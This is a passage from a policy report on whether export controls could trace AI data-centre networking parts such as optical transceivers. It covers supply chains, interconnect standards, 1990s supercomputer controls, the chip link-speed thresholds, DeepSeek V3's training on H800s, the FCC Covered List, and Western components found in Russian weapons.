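One of those customers is a reseller, which supplies smaller buyers and may be in yet another country. FS.COM, a Chinese company that sells networking parts online, is a large example. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 1.76 billion yuan, up 26%. Resellers routinely offer modules with the memory coded to suit a particular brand of switch, so a register that matched modules by brand and part number could lose track of a module at this step.

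The reseller sells the module to an integrator, a company that assembles servers, switches and cables into finished racks. If the integrator works in Taiwan or Mexico, the module enters the country as a loose part and leaves inside a rack. The shipping papers may describe only the rack. To track the modules, someone would have to attach a list of several hundred serial numbers to each rack and update it whenever a technician swapped a part during testing.

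The data-centre operator then takes delivery. It may be running the rack for a tenant, in which case the holder and the user are different companies. When a module fails under warranty, the operator sends it back and receives another, perhaps a repaired one that once belonged to someone else. The record must then include a new entry for the replacement and the old module's return journey, possibly all the way to Thailand.

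After some years the operator upgrades its network and sells the old modules to a broker, which is the sixth time they change hands. The broker tests them, sorts them into mixed lots and resells them. The original maker has no contract with the broker and no commercial reason to keep tracking the modules. This is the weakest point for a register, because the operator can truthfully report its sale while nobody reports the next owner.

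Small errors add up along such a chain. If every company passes on 98% of serial numbers correctly and the mistakes are independent, about 89% of records (0.98⁶) survive six handovers. Out of 60,000 modules, nearly 7,000 would have a broken record even if nobody cheated. An inspector would face the same difficulty as with innocent failures, but on a larger scale.

Most of the fastest modules probably change hands fewer times. LightCounting says that Eoptolink and another Chinese maker, HGG, have followed Innolight in selling directly to cloud companies. With two handovers and the same error rate, about 2,400 of the 60,000 records would break.

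Large buyers have also begun to demand better records for their own reasons. TrendForce's *Optical Interconnect Supply Chain Restructuring and Opportunities* (2026) reports that suppliers to the North American market now need capacity outside China and a fully transparent supply chain. In its August analysis, TrendForce adds that moving final assembly abroad may not satisfy US officials, and that Chinese makers will need to be able to trace their parts' country of origin. A regulator could build on such records, although a company buying for a hidden cluster will not ask for them. The records are also meant to prove where a module came from, so a regulator enforcing export controls would still need to find out where it went.

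Sales figures by country don't show where modules are finally used. According to DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing* (2026), the United States accounted for 57.3% of Innolight's revenue in 2025 and 61.7% in the first quarter of 2026. The Standard's *Zhongji Innolight's H1 2026 net profit surges 24 times* (2026) reports that about 95% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from overseas (39.61 billion of 41.78 billion yuan). The periods don't match exactly, but roughly a third of the company's sales seem to go to places other than the United States and mainland China. Some of those modules may end up in American data centres by way of an integrator in Asia, but the totals don't show how many.

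### Why a rival's module fits the same socket

Buyers can switch between module makers because engineers from competing companies have agreed in detail on how a module should behave. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, maintains the Ethernet standard, IEEE 802.3, which covers the signal.

A common type of 400-gigabit link, 400GBASE-DR4, uses four fibres in each direction and can be up to 500 metres long. Each fibre carries 53.125 billion pulses a second. Each pulse has one of four brightness levels and so represents two bits, which gives a total of 425 gigabits a second across the four fibres. Most of the extra 25 gigabits is for error correction. The sender turns every 514 units of data into a block of 544, and the receiver can repair up to 15 damaged units in each block. A receiver built to these rules can read the light from any maker's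 transmitter that also follows them.

IEEE 802.3 does not specify the module's shape. Groups of companies set the shapes through multi-source agreements, in which rivals publish common dimensions and electrical contacts. QSFP-DD and OSFP are the main shapes for 400 gigabits and above, and both have eight electrical lanes in each direction. A QSFP-DD socket also accepts older, slower QSFP modules. OSFP modules are larger and can shed more heat, but they do not fit a QSFP-DD socket, so a buyer has to match the shape as well as the signal. OSFP modules also vary among themselves. NVIDIA sells ones with cooling fins for its air-cooled switches and flat-topped ones for its network cards.

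A third agreement, the Common Management Interface Specification, governs how the switch and the module exchange information about the module. It fixes the layout of the module's memory, so a switch can read the identifying details, supported speeds and temperature from the same places, whoever made the module. This makes it easier to replace one maker's module with another's.

Switch makers sometimes limit this openness. Their software can read the maker's name in a module's memory and display a warning or block the module. Resellers get around such locks by rewriting that memory, which is why they sell the same module coded for several brands.

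Manufacturers also do not wait for the formal standard. They began shipping 1.6-terabit modules in 2025, while the IEEE was still drafting 802.3dj, the amendment for that speed.

Even when a module fits, a large cloud company will first test whether it works reliably in its own equipment, and the maker has to be able to deliver in volume. Counterpoint Research judges that Coherent and Lumentum lack the clean rooms, automated assembly and production yields to take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. In the short run, standards therefore do little to help a company that needs millions of modules switch makers, but they are much more useful to a buyer that needs 60,000 and can accept a few faulty ones. An export control would have to stop orders of that smaller size.

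### InfiniBand, NVLink and the open alternatives

Ethernet's main rival for traffic between racks is InfiniBand, which supercomputer builders have used for over two decades. An industry association publishes its specification, so other companies could make compatible parts, yet NVIDIA is almost the only supplier of current InfiniBand switches and cards. It is still often hard to tell from an optical module which network it serves, because NVIDIA sells models that work with both InfiniBand and Ethernet. The owner can also set some NVIDIA network cards to either.

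NVLink, which joins the GPUs inside NVIDIA's racks, is proprietary. NVIDIA designs the ports on the chips and the switches that connect them, and customers can't replace those switches with another maker's. In May 2025 NVIDIA announced NVLink Fusion, which lets selected partners attach their own processors to NVLink. Customers get more choice of processor, but NVIDIA still controls the link.

Three open specifications published in 2025 are meant to loosen such ties, though some loosen them more than others. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, whose founders include AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Meta and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of its specification in June. The specification keeps Ethernet's cables and optical modules and offers a replacement for RoCE, the addition that lets network cards access memory in other computers. With conventional RoCE, the packets of one transfer usually follow a single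 path and have to arrive in order, so one lost packet can hold up those behind it. Ultra Ethernet cards spread the packets over many paths and put each in its proper place in memory whenever it arrives. Operators can then use ordinary Ethernet switches for more of the tasks that used to lead them to buy InfiniBand.

This matters for export controls because it makes more suppliers' switches and cards good enough for training. Anyone can download the specification, and Chinese companies, including Huawei and Tencent, had joined the consortium before the specification came out.

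UALink competes with NVLink inside the tightly connected group. Its first specification, from April 2025, allows up to 1,024 AI chips to read and write one another's memory over lanes of 200 gigabits a second. The companies behind it include AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba. UALink uses Ethernet's electrical signalling, so makers can reuse much of their existing cable and connector technology. Because the port has to be part of the AI chip, UALink could give owners of compatible chips a choice of switch makers, but it doesn't help those who already own NVIDIA GPUs.

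Huawei published version 2.0 of its own link, UnifiedBus, in September 2025 and invited other companies to build products for it. At the same event it announced a system of up to 8,192 of its Ascend AI chips, planned for late 2026, compared with 384 in the previous version. Other makers may or may not adopt the specification, but the larger benefit for a Chinese buyer is that Huawei can supply the AI chips, the switches and the link as one system. A US refusal to sell NVIDIA or Broadcom switches therefore matters less. The number of these systems Huawei can build depends on its supply of chips.

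Buyers' choice of makers is growing fastest for equipment that connects racks. Within the rack, the link usually comes with the AI chip, so controlling the fastest links would in practice mean controlling the chips or complete systems.

### What an order reveals about its use

A bank renewing its data centre, a telecoms operator upgrading an exchange, a cloud company and an AI developer can all order the same 400-gigabit module. The module converts bits in the same way whether they encode a bank payment or a gradient from AI training. The order form contains a part number, a quantity and a delivery address, and the part number is the least useful of the three for working out what the buyer intends.

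Telecoms networks and AI data centres also use some of the same types of equipment. Long-distance links, such as those between cities, rely on coherent modules, which encode data in the phase of light as well as its strength. Cignal AI expected plug-in coherent modules to carry more than 60% of telecoms bandwidth by 2026. In the first quarter of that year, makers began shipping a newer generation, 800ZR+, in volume to Meta, which uses it to connect AI data centres. A rule meant for links between AI sites could easily restrict telephone companies as well.

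Purchases of the fastest modules, though, reveal more about the buyer, since few banks could use thousands of 1.6-terabit modules. Counterpoint Research reports that over 90% of the leading Chinese makers' revenue from 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules comes from overseas, mainly from large American cloud companies. It says US chip controls have kept China's own cloud companies to smaller, less dense clusters that use 100- to 400-gigabit modules. Eoptolink's customers include Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Because there are so few makers and large buyers, a regulator could ask both to report their deliveries and then look closely at the remaining sales.

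Shortages also help, for now. Cignal AI says a lack of components is slowing the usual fall in prices. According to Tom's Hardware, Coherent and Lumentum are running at capacity and have orders for about 30% more than they can make. Such makers have good reason to serve established customers first, so a newcomer may struggle to buy tens of thousands of fast modules without attracting attention.

A reseller might also notice a large order. FS.COM's half-year revenue from all its products is about $260 million, at the exchange rate DealStreetAsia uses for Innolight's results. The transceivers for a 10,000-chip cluster would cost $10 million to $30 million, or 4% to 11% of that revenue. An order this large would stand out, and an honest reseller would ask about it. The buyer could avoid questions by dividing the order among ten companies over several months.

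A speed threshold would also have to keep rising. In the first quarter of 2026, shipments of 800-gigabit modules more than tripled from a year earlier, and these modules now make up most of those rated at 400 gigabits or more. A reporting rule that started at 800 gigabits would already cover most of the high-speed market, while one that started at 1.6 terabits would leave out the 800-gigabit modules that many current AI clusters use.

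The buyer could also use more modules of a slower type, since two 400-gigabit modules carry as much data as one 800-gigabit module. The buyer would then need more switch ports, fibre and power, and a large cluster may need another layer of switches. This raises the cost of the network, which is a small part of the cluster's total cost, but the buyer would be ordering a class of module that banks and telecoms operators routinely buy.

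## What happened when export rules were written around the connections between computers?

The United States has some experience with speed thresholds in export controls. Its supercomputer controls of the 1990s were hard to apply to clusters of ordinary machines. One entry on its control list still covers equipment that links computers, and its first rule on AI chips depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips.

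### Supercomputers and clusters in the 1990s

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer exports to communist countries, partly because nuclear weapons designers and codebreakers relied on the most powerful machines. In 1991 the United States and Japan, the two main suppliers, agreed to define a supercomputer as a machine capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Selling one to many destinations required safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance. Ordinary products soon reached that threshold. In 1993 an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton to lift the limits because the company's machines now exceeded them. The threshold rose to 1,500 Mtops in 1994.

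The rating applied to one machine at a time. Under the official formula, exporters did not add up the ratings of computers joined by a local network, so a buyer could import many machines rated below the threshold and connect them afterwards.

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study of whether the controls could still work. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that such controls rest on three premises: some important military problems need powerful computers, hostile countries can pursue those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. The study called this last property controllability and treated it as a matter of degree. A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap in its basic version, easy to upgrade without the maker's help, old enough to have a second-hand market, or sold by dealers, or if many are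 in use. Companies' estimates of the number at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.

Transceivers, which are small, cheap, numerous and often resold, do badly on most of these tests.

Goodman and colleagues concluded that in mid-1995 nobody could effectively control computers rated below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. They expected this limit to pass 16,000 Mtops before the end of the decade. They based these figures on workstations and servers with several processors sharing one memory, and assumed that such machines would become uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped.

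The study also found most clusters uncontrollable, because their parts were ordinary workstations, commercial networks and free software, but it did not use clusters to set the threshold. The links in a cluster were 10 to 100 times worse, in both capacity and delay, than those in a more tightly built machine. Clusters of up to about 16 workstations did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but poorly on problems whose pieces constantly exchange results, such as weather prediction. A cluster could therefore have the same rating as a supercomputer without being able to do all the same work.

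In January 1996 the government let exporters sell computers without a licence to countries such as China and Russia, up to 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. It criticised the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. It also found little unrestricted foreign supply above 2,000 Mtops, since Japan and Germany had similar controls and Chinese, Indian and Russian machines lagged well behind.

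The auditors asked government agencies whether countries of concern had upgraded exported computers beyond the permitted level, and received no evidence that they had. This is weak reassurance, because American officials who checked exported machines could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it, and China had allowed no such visits before June 1998. The report does describe a simpler violation, in which 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

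### Did clustering defeat the controls?

Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective and gave clustering as the main reason. The threshold for China and Russia was now 28,000 Mtops, but people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 Mtops from readily available parts. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, which had the same threshold. The fastest mass-market processor of August 2000 was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 Mtops, so about 20 of them would add up to 70,000.

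GAO acknowledged that adding up the ratings overstates what a cluster can do, because it ignores the time spent distributing work and exchanging results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. It also found that clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, since staff had to do by hand much of the work that a supercomputer vendor's software would automate.

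The threshold also rose because single machines were becoming more powerful. When the government chose 28,000 Mtops, it expected computers with eight ordinary processors and a rating of 26,000 Mtops to be widely available within months. It discussed clustering in its justification but did not use it to set the number. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2001), the government did recognise in its justification for the next increase, in January 2001, that clustering would spread computing power. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the threshold went from 85,000 to 190,000 Mtops in January 2002. The new threshold was almost a thousand times the 1991 figure, though the rules had also changed in other ways.

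Clustering was only part of the reason the controls weakened. Faster ordinary computers would have forced the threshold up anyway. But even an up-to-date threshold on single machines did not limit what a buyer could assemble by clustering them, at least for problems that could be divided. Some problems could not be divided, and officials thought controls on specialised supercomputers might still hold back work on those. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), a follow-up to the Stanford study, judged hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

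The 2000 report lists restricting the network as an alternative among twelve ideas for repairing the system. Government officials and industry representatives told GAO that controlling switches and interface cards would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The equipment was cheap, and companies made it all over the world. A control could work only if every maker was in the United States or in a country bound to enforce American aims. The industry had a commercial interest in making this argument, and GAO did not do its own test of the idea, but specialists from the weapons laboratories agreed with the industry.

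The industry representatives made an exception for some expensive equipment that was proprietary and needed the vendor's support. The closest modern equivalents are NVIDIA's NVLink and, to a lesser extent, InfiniBand. Ethernet is much closer to the equipment they thought could not be controlled.

### Entry 4A003.g and today's networking parts

Entry 4A003.g of the US control list covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of digital computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 gigabytes a second per link in one direction. The United States shares this wording with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their control lists. The limit was 80 megabytes a second in the 1990s, and a later version set it at 1.25 gigabytes.

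Two gigabytes a second is 16 gigabits a second, so a 400-gigabit port runs at 25 times the limit. On speed alone, the entry would cover the network equipment in almost any modern data centre, but a note exempts several kinds of equipment. It exempts internal connections, such as the circuit board that joins the parts of a server, and passive equipment, which includes plain copper cables and fibres. It also exempts "network access controllers" and "communications channel controllers". The regulations define a network access controller as an interface to a shared network that picks out the data addressed to it, and they give the IEEE 802 family of standards, which includes Ethernet, as an example. An ordinary Ethernet card fits this description well.

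Transceivers and Ethernet switches contain active electronics, so the exemption for passive equipment does not cover them. They generally fall outside the rule anyway, because it applies only to equipment "specially designed" to pool the power of several computers, and their makers sell them for any network. InfiniBand switches are harder to classify, since supercomputers have long been one of their main uses.

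NVLink switches are even harder to classify. Their purpose is to make many GPUs work together, which sounds like aggregation. If each tray of GPUs counts as a computer, the links between trays are external and the entry could apply. If the whole rack is one computer, as NVIDIA suggests by calling it a giant GPU, the links are internal and exempt. The exporter has to choose a classification or ask BIS for one.

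Much of the equipment outside 4A003.g falls under lower-tier entries such as 5A991, which covers telecommunications equipment. These entries require licences mainly for heavily sanctioned countries and generally not for civilian sales to China. A switch that encrypts traffic may fall under 5A002, the encryption entry, although a licence exception allows many such sales. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), an overview by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists supercomputers, advanced chips and anything containing them, certain high-bandwidth memory and certain servers as controlled items. It does not list switches, network cards or transceivers as a group, but it is short and may not be complete.

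The rules treat these parts differently when they are shipped inside a system with AI chips. Entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain a controlled AI chip. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also added paragraphs to nine entries to identify other products that reach the same performance limits. An exporter who ships a complete rack of controlled GPUs therefore needs a licence for the rack, including its switches, network cards and cables. A spare Ethernet switch shipped separately gets its own classification and may need no licence. A buyer who has obtained smuggled AI chips could therefore order much of the network for them openly.

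Rules about users and uses close part of this gap. Most companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties, cannot receive even an ordinary cable that falls under US jurisdiction without a licence. Another rule can require a licence for otherwise unrestricted items when the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops in double precision or 200 in single precision within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of 400 racks. (A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second.) NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at about 67 trillion single-precision operations a second, so about 3,000 of them would reach the single-precision threshold.

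These rules depend on what the seller knows. According to Morgan Lewis, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and one exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty in 2025 for violations under that standard. BIS tells companies that sell AI chips to look more closely at data centres with at least 10 megawatts of power for servers containing those chips. A transceiver maker that sells through a distributor and a reseller may never learn which building its goods end up in.

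### The 600-gigabyte threshold

In October 2022 BIS applied a link-speed test to the AI chips themselves. Under the new entry 3A090, a chip needed a licence for China if it reached two thresholds. The first was a compute rating of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved. The second was a combined speed of 600 gigabytes a second, in both directions, across all the chip's connections except those to its memory. NVIDIA's A100 reached both. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a rating of 4,992, and its NVLink connections alone carry 600 gigabytes a second.

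The rule restricted only chips that met both the computing and the connection-speed thresholds, so NVIDIA could comply by slowing the links without reducing computing speed. It announced the A800 for Chinese customers in November 2022, and the H800, a version of the newer H100, followed in early 2023. Both had 400 gigabytes a second of NVLink capacity. Their total stayed below the threshold of 600 gigabytes a second, even including the standard connection to the rest of the server.

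| Chip | Compute rating | NVLink (GB/s) | All counted links (GB/s) | Over both 2022 thresholds? | Over the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 664 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 464 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 1,028 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 528 | no | yes |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | 1,028 | no | no |

The A100 needed an export licence and the H800 didn't, even though the H800 had more than three times the A100's compute rating. A data transfer between chips that was limited only by NVLink would take 2.25 times as long on an H800 as on an H100. Work that stayed on one chip would run almost as fast, except for double-precision scientific calculations, which NVIDIA had also slowed.

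BIS removed the link test in October 2023. It had concluded that chips just below the old limits could still train large AI models almost as well as the controlled ones. A chip with a rating of 4,800 now needed a licence whatever its link speed. BIS also added a measure of performance density, the rating divided by the area of the chip, so that buyers could not simply use many smaller chips instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a more practical reason as well, which was to simplify the calculations. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule. (BIS also asked for ideas on confining chips to small pods.)

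The link test had helped distinguish chips made for clusters from chips made for other purposes. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has no NVLink but has a compute rating of about 5,300. The 2023 rule covered it, although the 2022 rule had not. BIS had to create a licence exception that let exporters of some less sensitive chips notify the government in advance instead of applying for a full licence.

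Without a link test, NVIDIA could also cut a chip's compute and keep its link speed, the reverse of what it had done with the H800. Its next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's compute rating but all of its NVLink speed. In April 2025 NVIDIA disclosed that the US government would require a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made link speed a criterion again, eighteen months after BIS had dropped it from the published rule.

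### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. According to the company's technical report (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The full run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster, and most of that time went to training on 14.8 trillion tokens.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes how the engineers worked around the slower links. Each GPU's NVLink could carry 200 gigabytes a second in one direction in theory, and about 160 in practice. During training, they avoided tensor parallelism, the method that needs the fastest links. They relied instead on pipeline parallelism and mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the many small networks, or experts, in a layer.

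V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, and the experts are spread over eight servers. If a token's experts were all in different servers, its data might have to cross the slower network between servers eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The sending GPU transmits one copy to each of those servers, where NVLink carries it to the right GPUs. This reduces traffic on the InfiniBand network between servers, where each GPU had only 50 gigabytes a second of capacity.

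Even then, the exchanges between servers took about as long as the arithmetic. The engineers overlapped the two and set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for communication. That 15% share doesn't measure the export rule's effect, because an H100 cluster running the same model would also have needed some capacity for communication.

Cremean (2025), a law review article, calls DeepSeek an ongoing case study of whether AI export controls work. DeepSeek's experience makes it fairly clear that a capable team could train a very strong model on chips that met the 600-gigabyte threshold. DeepSeek did not publish a matching run on H100s, so nobody outside the company can say how much extra time or engineering effort the slower links required. Some of the savings came from choices that would have helped on any recent chip, such as using 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic.

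V3 is much weaker evidence about a control on networking parts. The 2022 threshold slowed the links inside the server but did not restrict the network between servers. The H800 kept nearly all of the H100's computing power for AI, and DeepSeek gave every GPU its own 400-gigabit InfiniBand card to connect it to other servers. A buyer who could not get fast network cards or switches would face a different problem. V3 was also trained on 2,048 chips, far fewer than the 100,000 or more in the largest clusters.

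### Where to set the threshold

Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on reporting large clusters to the US government, applied its network criterion of 100 gigabits a second only to machines in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. About 100,000 H100s would reach that capacity in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's cluster had about 2% of that capacity. In September 2024 BIS proposed raising the network criterion to 300 gigabits a second, but President Trump revoked the order before BIS issued a final rule.

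The capacity requirement exempted ordinary data centres. Many of them had 100-gigabit links in 2023, but hardly any had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The requirement that all the machines be in one data centre was more problematic, because companies already train models across several buildings.

An official writing an export rule for networking parts can't use the same method. A switch has its own speed, but the capacity of the cluster it will join depends on what the buyer connects to it. The official could limit the rule to parts "specially designed" for AI, as 4A003.g does for aggregating computers, but makers sell much of the same Ethernet equipment to all kinds of customers. A rule based on the buyer's intended use would avoid that problem only if the seller knew what that use was.

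The remaining criterion is the speed of the part. Without its exemptions, the 16-gigabit limit in 4A003.g would cover the 25-gigabit ports found in ordinary business servers. A limit above 400 gigabits would exclude those servers, but it would have left the whole network used to train DeepSeek-V3 uncontrolled. Covering that network would mean controlling 400-gigabit equipment, and manufacturers ship tens of millions of transceivers a year that run at that speed or faster.

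## How well have regulators traced small, widely sold components?

No government has yet tried to trace AI networking hardware, but governments have recently made two attempts to trace other small electronic parts. In October 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began to block devices that contain chips from certain Chinese companies. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have also tried to keep their electronics out of Russian weapons.

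The FCC's rules protect American networks from suspect imports. They matter here only as evidence of how well regulators can trace parts, because they do not limit anyone's computing power for AI.

### The Covered List and the July rule

Almost every electronic device needs FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell it in the United States. The FCC can regulate any device that emits radio energy, even as a side effect, and Quinn notes that this includes optical transceivers. Under a 2020 law, the FCC also keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that national security bodies have judged an unacceptable risk, and equipment on the list cannot get authorisation.

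The FCC's Covered List at first named companies, such as Huawei for telecoms equipment and Hikvision for video surveillance. It has since grown to cover whole categories of foreign-produced technology (Badgi, *The FCC Covered List*, 2026). The FCC added drones in December 2025, consumer routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), these entries do not single out any country, but most observers take China to be the target.

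The FCC's list of companies stopped Huawei from getting new products authorised, but another company could still put a Huawei chip in its own product and sell that. In October 2025 the FCC closed part of this gap by barring devices that contain a listed company's modular transmitter, a ready-made radio unit. On 22 July 2026 it extended the ban to devices containing any of a listed company's "logic-bearing hardware components". The test in the order (FCC, 2026) is whether the agency would have had to refuse the device if the listed company had made all of it.

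The definition of "logic-bearing" is very broad. It includes any part that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles a second, and nearly all modern digital circuits run far faster than that. Mondaq lists microprocessors, Wi-Fi chips and optical transceivers among the parts the rule could cover. Cables, connectors, resistors and metal housings are exempt. Entry 4A003.g of the export control list similarly exempts passive equipment.

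### Two blocked products and a missing list

The rule took effect on 13 October. Nine days later the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because both contained a chip from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The FCC called this its first enforcement of the rule but did not name the products, according to The Vanguard USA's *FCC blocks two devices over Huawei unit HiSilicon's chip* (2026). The Verge, a technology news site, identified the chip as the Hi3516CV610, which online sellers often bundle with a Sony camera sensor.

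This was an easy case because HiSilicon is Huawei's best-known chip business and openly advertises the chip for surveillance cameras. A manufacturer trying to avoid less famous suppliers would have had more trouble, because nobody has published a full list of the component makers the rule covers.

Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains why. The Covered List automatically includes the subsidiaries and affiliates of the companies it names. Since 2023, those companies have had to tell the FCC which of their subsidiaries make finished equipment, but not which ones make components. Huawei's 2023 filing did not mention its subsidiary HiSilicon, and Huawei has never updated the filing. The omission may not have broken any rule, since HiSilicon mainly designs chips. The FCC has published a list of some affiliates, but it is more than a year old. The Covered List entry for the drone makers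 DJI and Autel also includes their joint-venture partners and companies with technology licences, which outsiders may be unable to identify. Another rule will eventually require complete lists of subsidiaries and affiliates, but it had not taken effect by November 2026.

The FCC relies mainly on applicants to declare that their products comply. Applicants have to investigate their own suppliers to do this honestly, but a dishonest one can sign without checking. The agency has asked for comments on requiring a bill of materials, which lists every part in a device. Independent testing offers little reassurance so far, since laboratories in China tested 82% of electronics in 2025 and American ones about 4%, according to FCC chair Brendan Carr (The Korea Times, *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, 2026). The FCC has voted to exclude the Chinese laboratories, but the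 ban doesn't start until December 2028.

Two blocked products are therefore weak evidence of how many others with forbidden chips are on sale. The rule also applies only to new authorisations, so products the FCC approved earlier can contain the same chip.

Even so, the FCC has an easier job than an export authority would have with transceivers, because it approves models. If a technician finds a forbidden chip in one sample of a dashboard camera, the finding applies to every camera of that model, whoever buys it. An export rule would allow one buyer to have a transceiver and refuse the identical part to another, so officials would need to know where each unit went, which they could not learn by opening it.

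### The draft ban on Chinese transceivers

The July rule affects a transceiver only if a company on the Covered List made it or a logic-bearing part inside it. Innolight and Eoptolink are not on the list, but the draft ban on new Chinese models that Reuters reported in August 2026 would cover their new transceivers. According to Hindustan Times' account of the Reuters report, the agency would first bar all new models and then exempt many non-Chinese makers.

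For other products, the FCC already lets foreign makers apply for conditional approval if they disclose their owners and suppliers and commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. By late November 2026, 71 companies had conditional approval, and reviews took 24 days on average, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). Makers have to provide the information themselves, and they have good reason to do so if they want American customers. An export authority can ask a foreign buyer for similar information, but a buyer with another source of transceivers can decline to answer.

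Officials would still have to decide which makers count as Chinese, and a factory's location would not always settle that. *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that by 2025 leading Chinese makers could meet American demand entirely from factories outside China, in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. It also describes a joint venture in Singapore in which a subsidiary of the Chinese optical-parts maker TFC holds 35%.

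Earlier bans let companies keep importing and selling models that were already authorised. If the FCC treats transceivers the same way, American data centres could keep buying today's Chinese models, though a changed model would need a new authorisation. The exemption may not be permanent, because the FCC (2026) ended imports of some previously authorised equipment that it had put on the Covered List in 2024 or earlier.

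The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include large cloud companies, asked the FCC in a letter on 13 August to leave transceivers off the list. ITI's general counsel, John Miller, later said that AI chips companies had already bought could sit unused for lack of transceivers, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). Executives from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Cisco said at a White House meeting that American companies could need up to a decade to comply. These companies have a commercial interest in a high estimate, and most of that time would probably go into building new factories rather than tracing parts.

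One option under consideration would limit the ban to modules of 3.2 terabits a second, which manufacturers do not expect to produce in volume until 2028. Because hardly anyone has installed these modules, officials could require proper records from the first sale. The ban would not affect any transceivers now in use.

In June 2026 the Defense Department separately added Innolight to its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Quinn points out that the resulting restrictions bind only the Pentagon, so a private cloud company can still buy from Innolight.

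The transceiver ban was moving forward in mid-November, but the administration could still shelve it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). The government had made no formal announcement by the start of December, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *美限制陸光通訊產業陰影下 陸光晶片巨頭年內四度擴產* (2026).

### Western electronics in Russian weapons

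Export controls on Russia are a closer parallel to a control on networking parts, because both would depend on who ends up with each unit. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others banned or required licences for exports to Russia of a wide range of electronics, including many ordinary commercial chips that had needed no licence before.

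Investigators soon had plenty of evidence from Russian missiles and drones that landed in Ukraine. *Silicon Lifeline* (Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, examined 27 Russian military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components. American companies had made most of them. About 80 kinds were subject to US export controls, which suggests that Russia could buy many of the others freely before the war.

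A larger study by the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts, *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), analysed about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons. Companies headquartered in the countries imposing the controls accounted for 95% of these components, and American companies alone for 72%. These shares cover only the parts that investigators recovered and identified, and may differ from the shares in the whole arsenal. A part's brand also does not show how it reached Russia or whether it arrived before the controls took effect.

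Date codes on components can show when they were made. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at Kharkiv in January 2024. It found more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them from companies based in the United States. Most of the legible date codes were from 2021 to 2023, and the missile could not have left the factory before March 2023. By then, North Korea had been under UN sanctions for more than 16 years.

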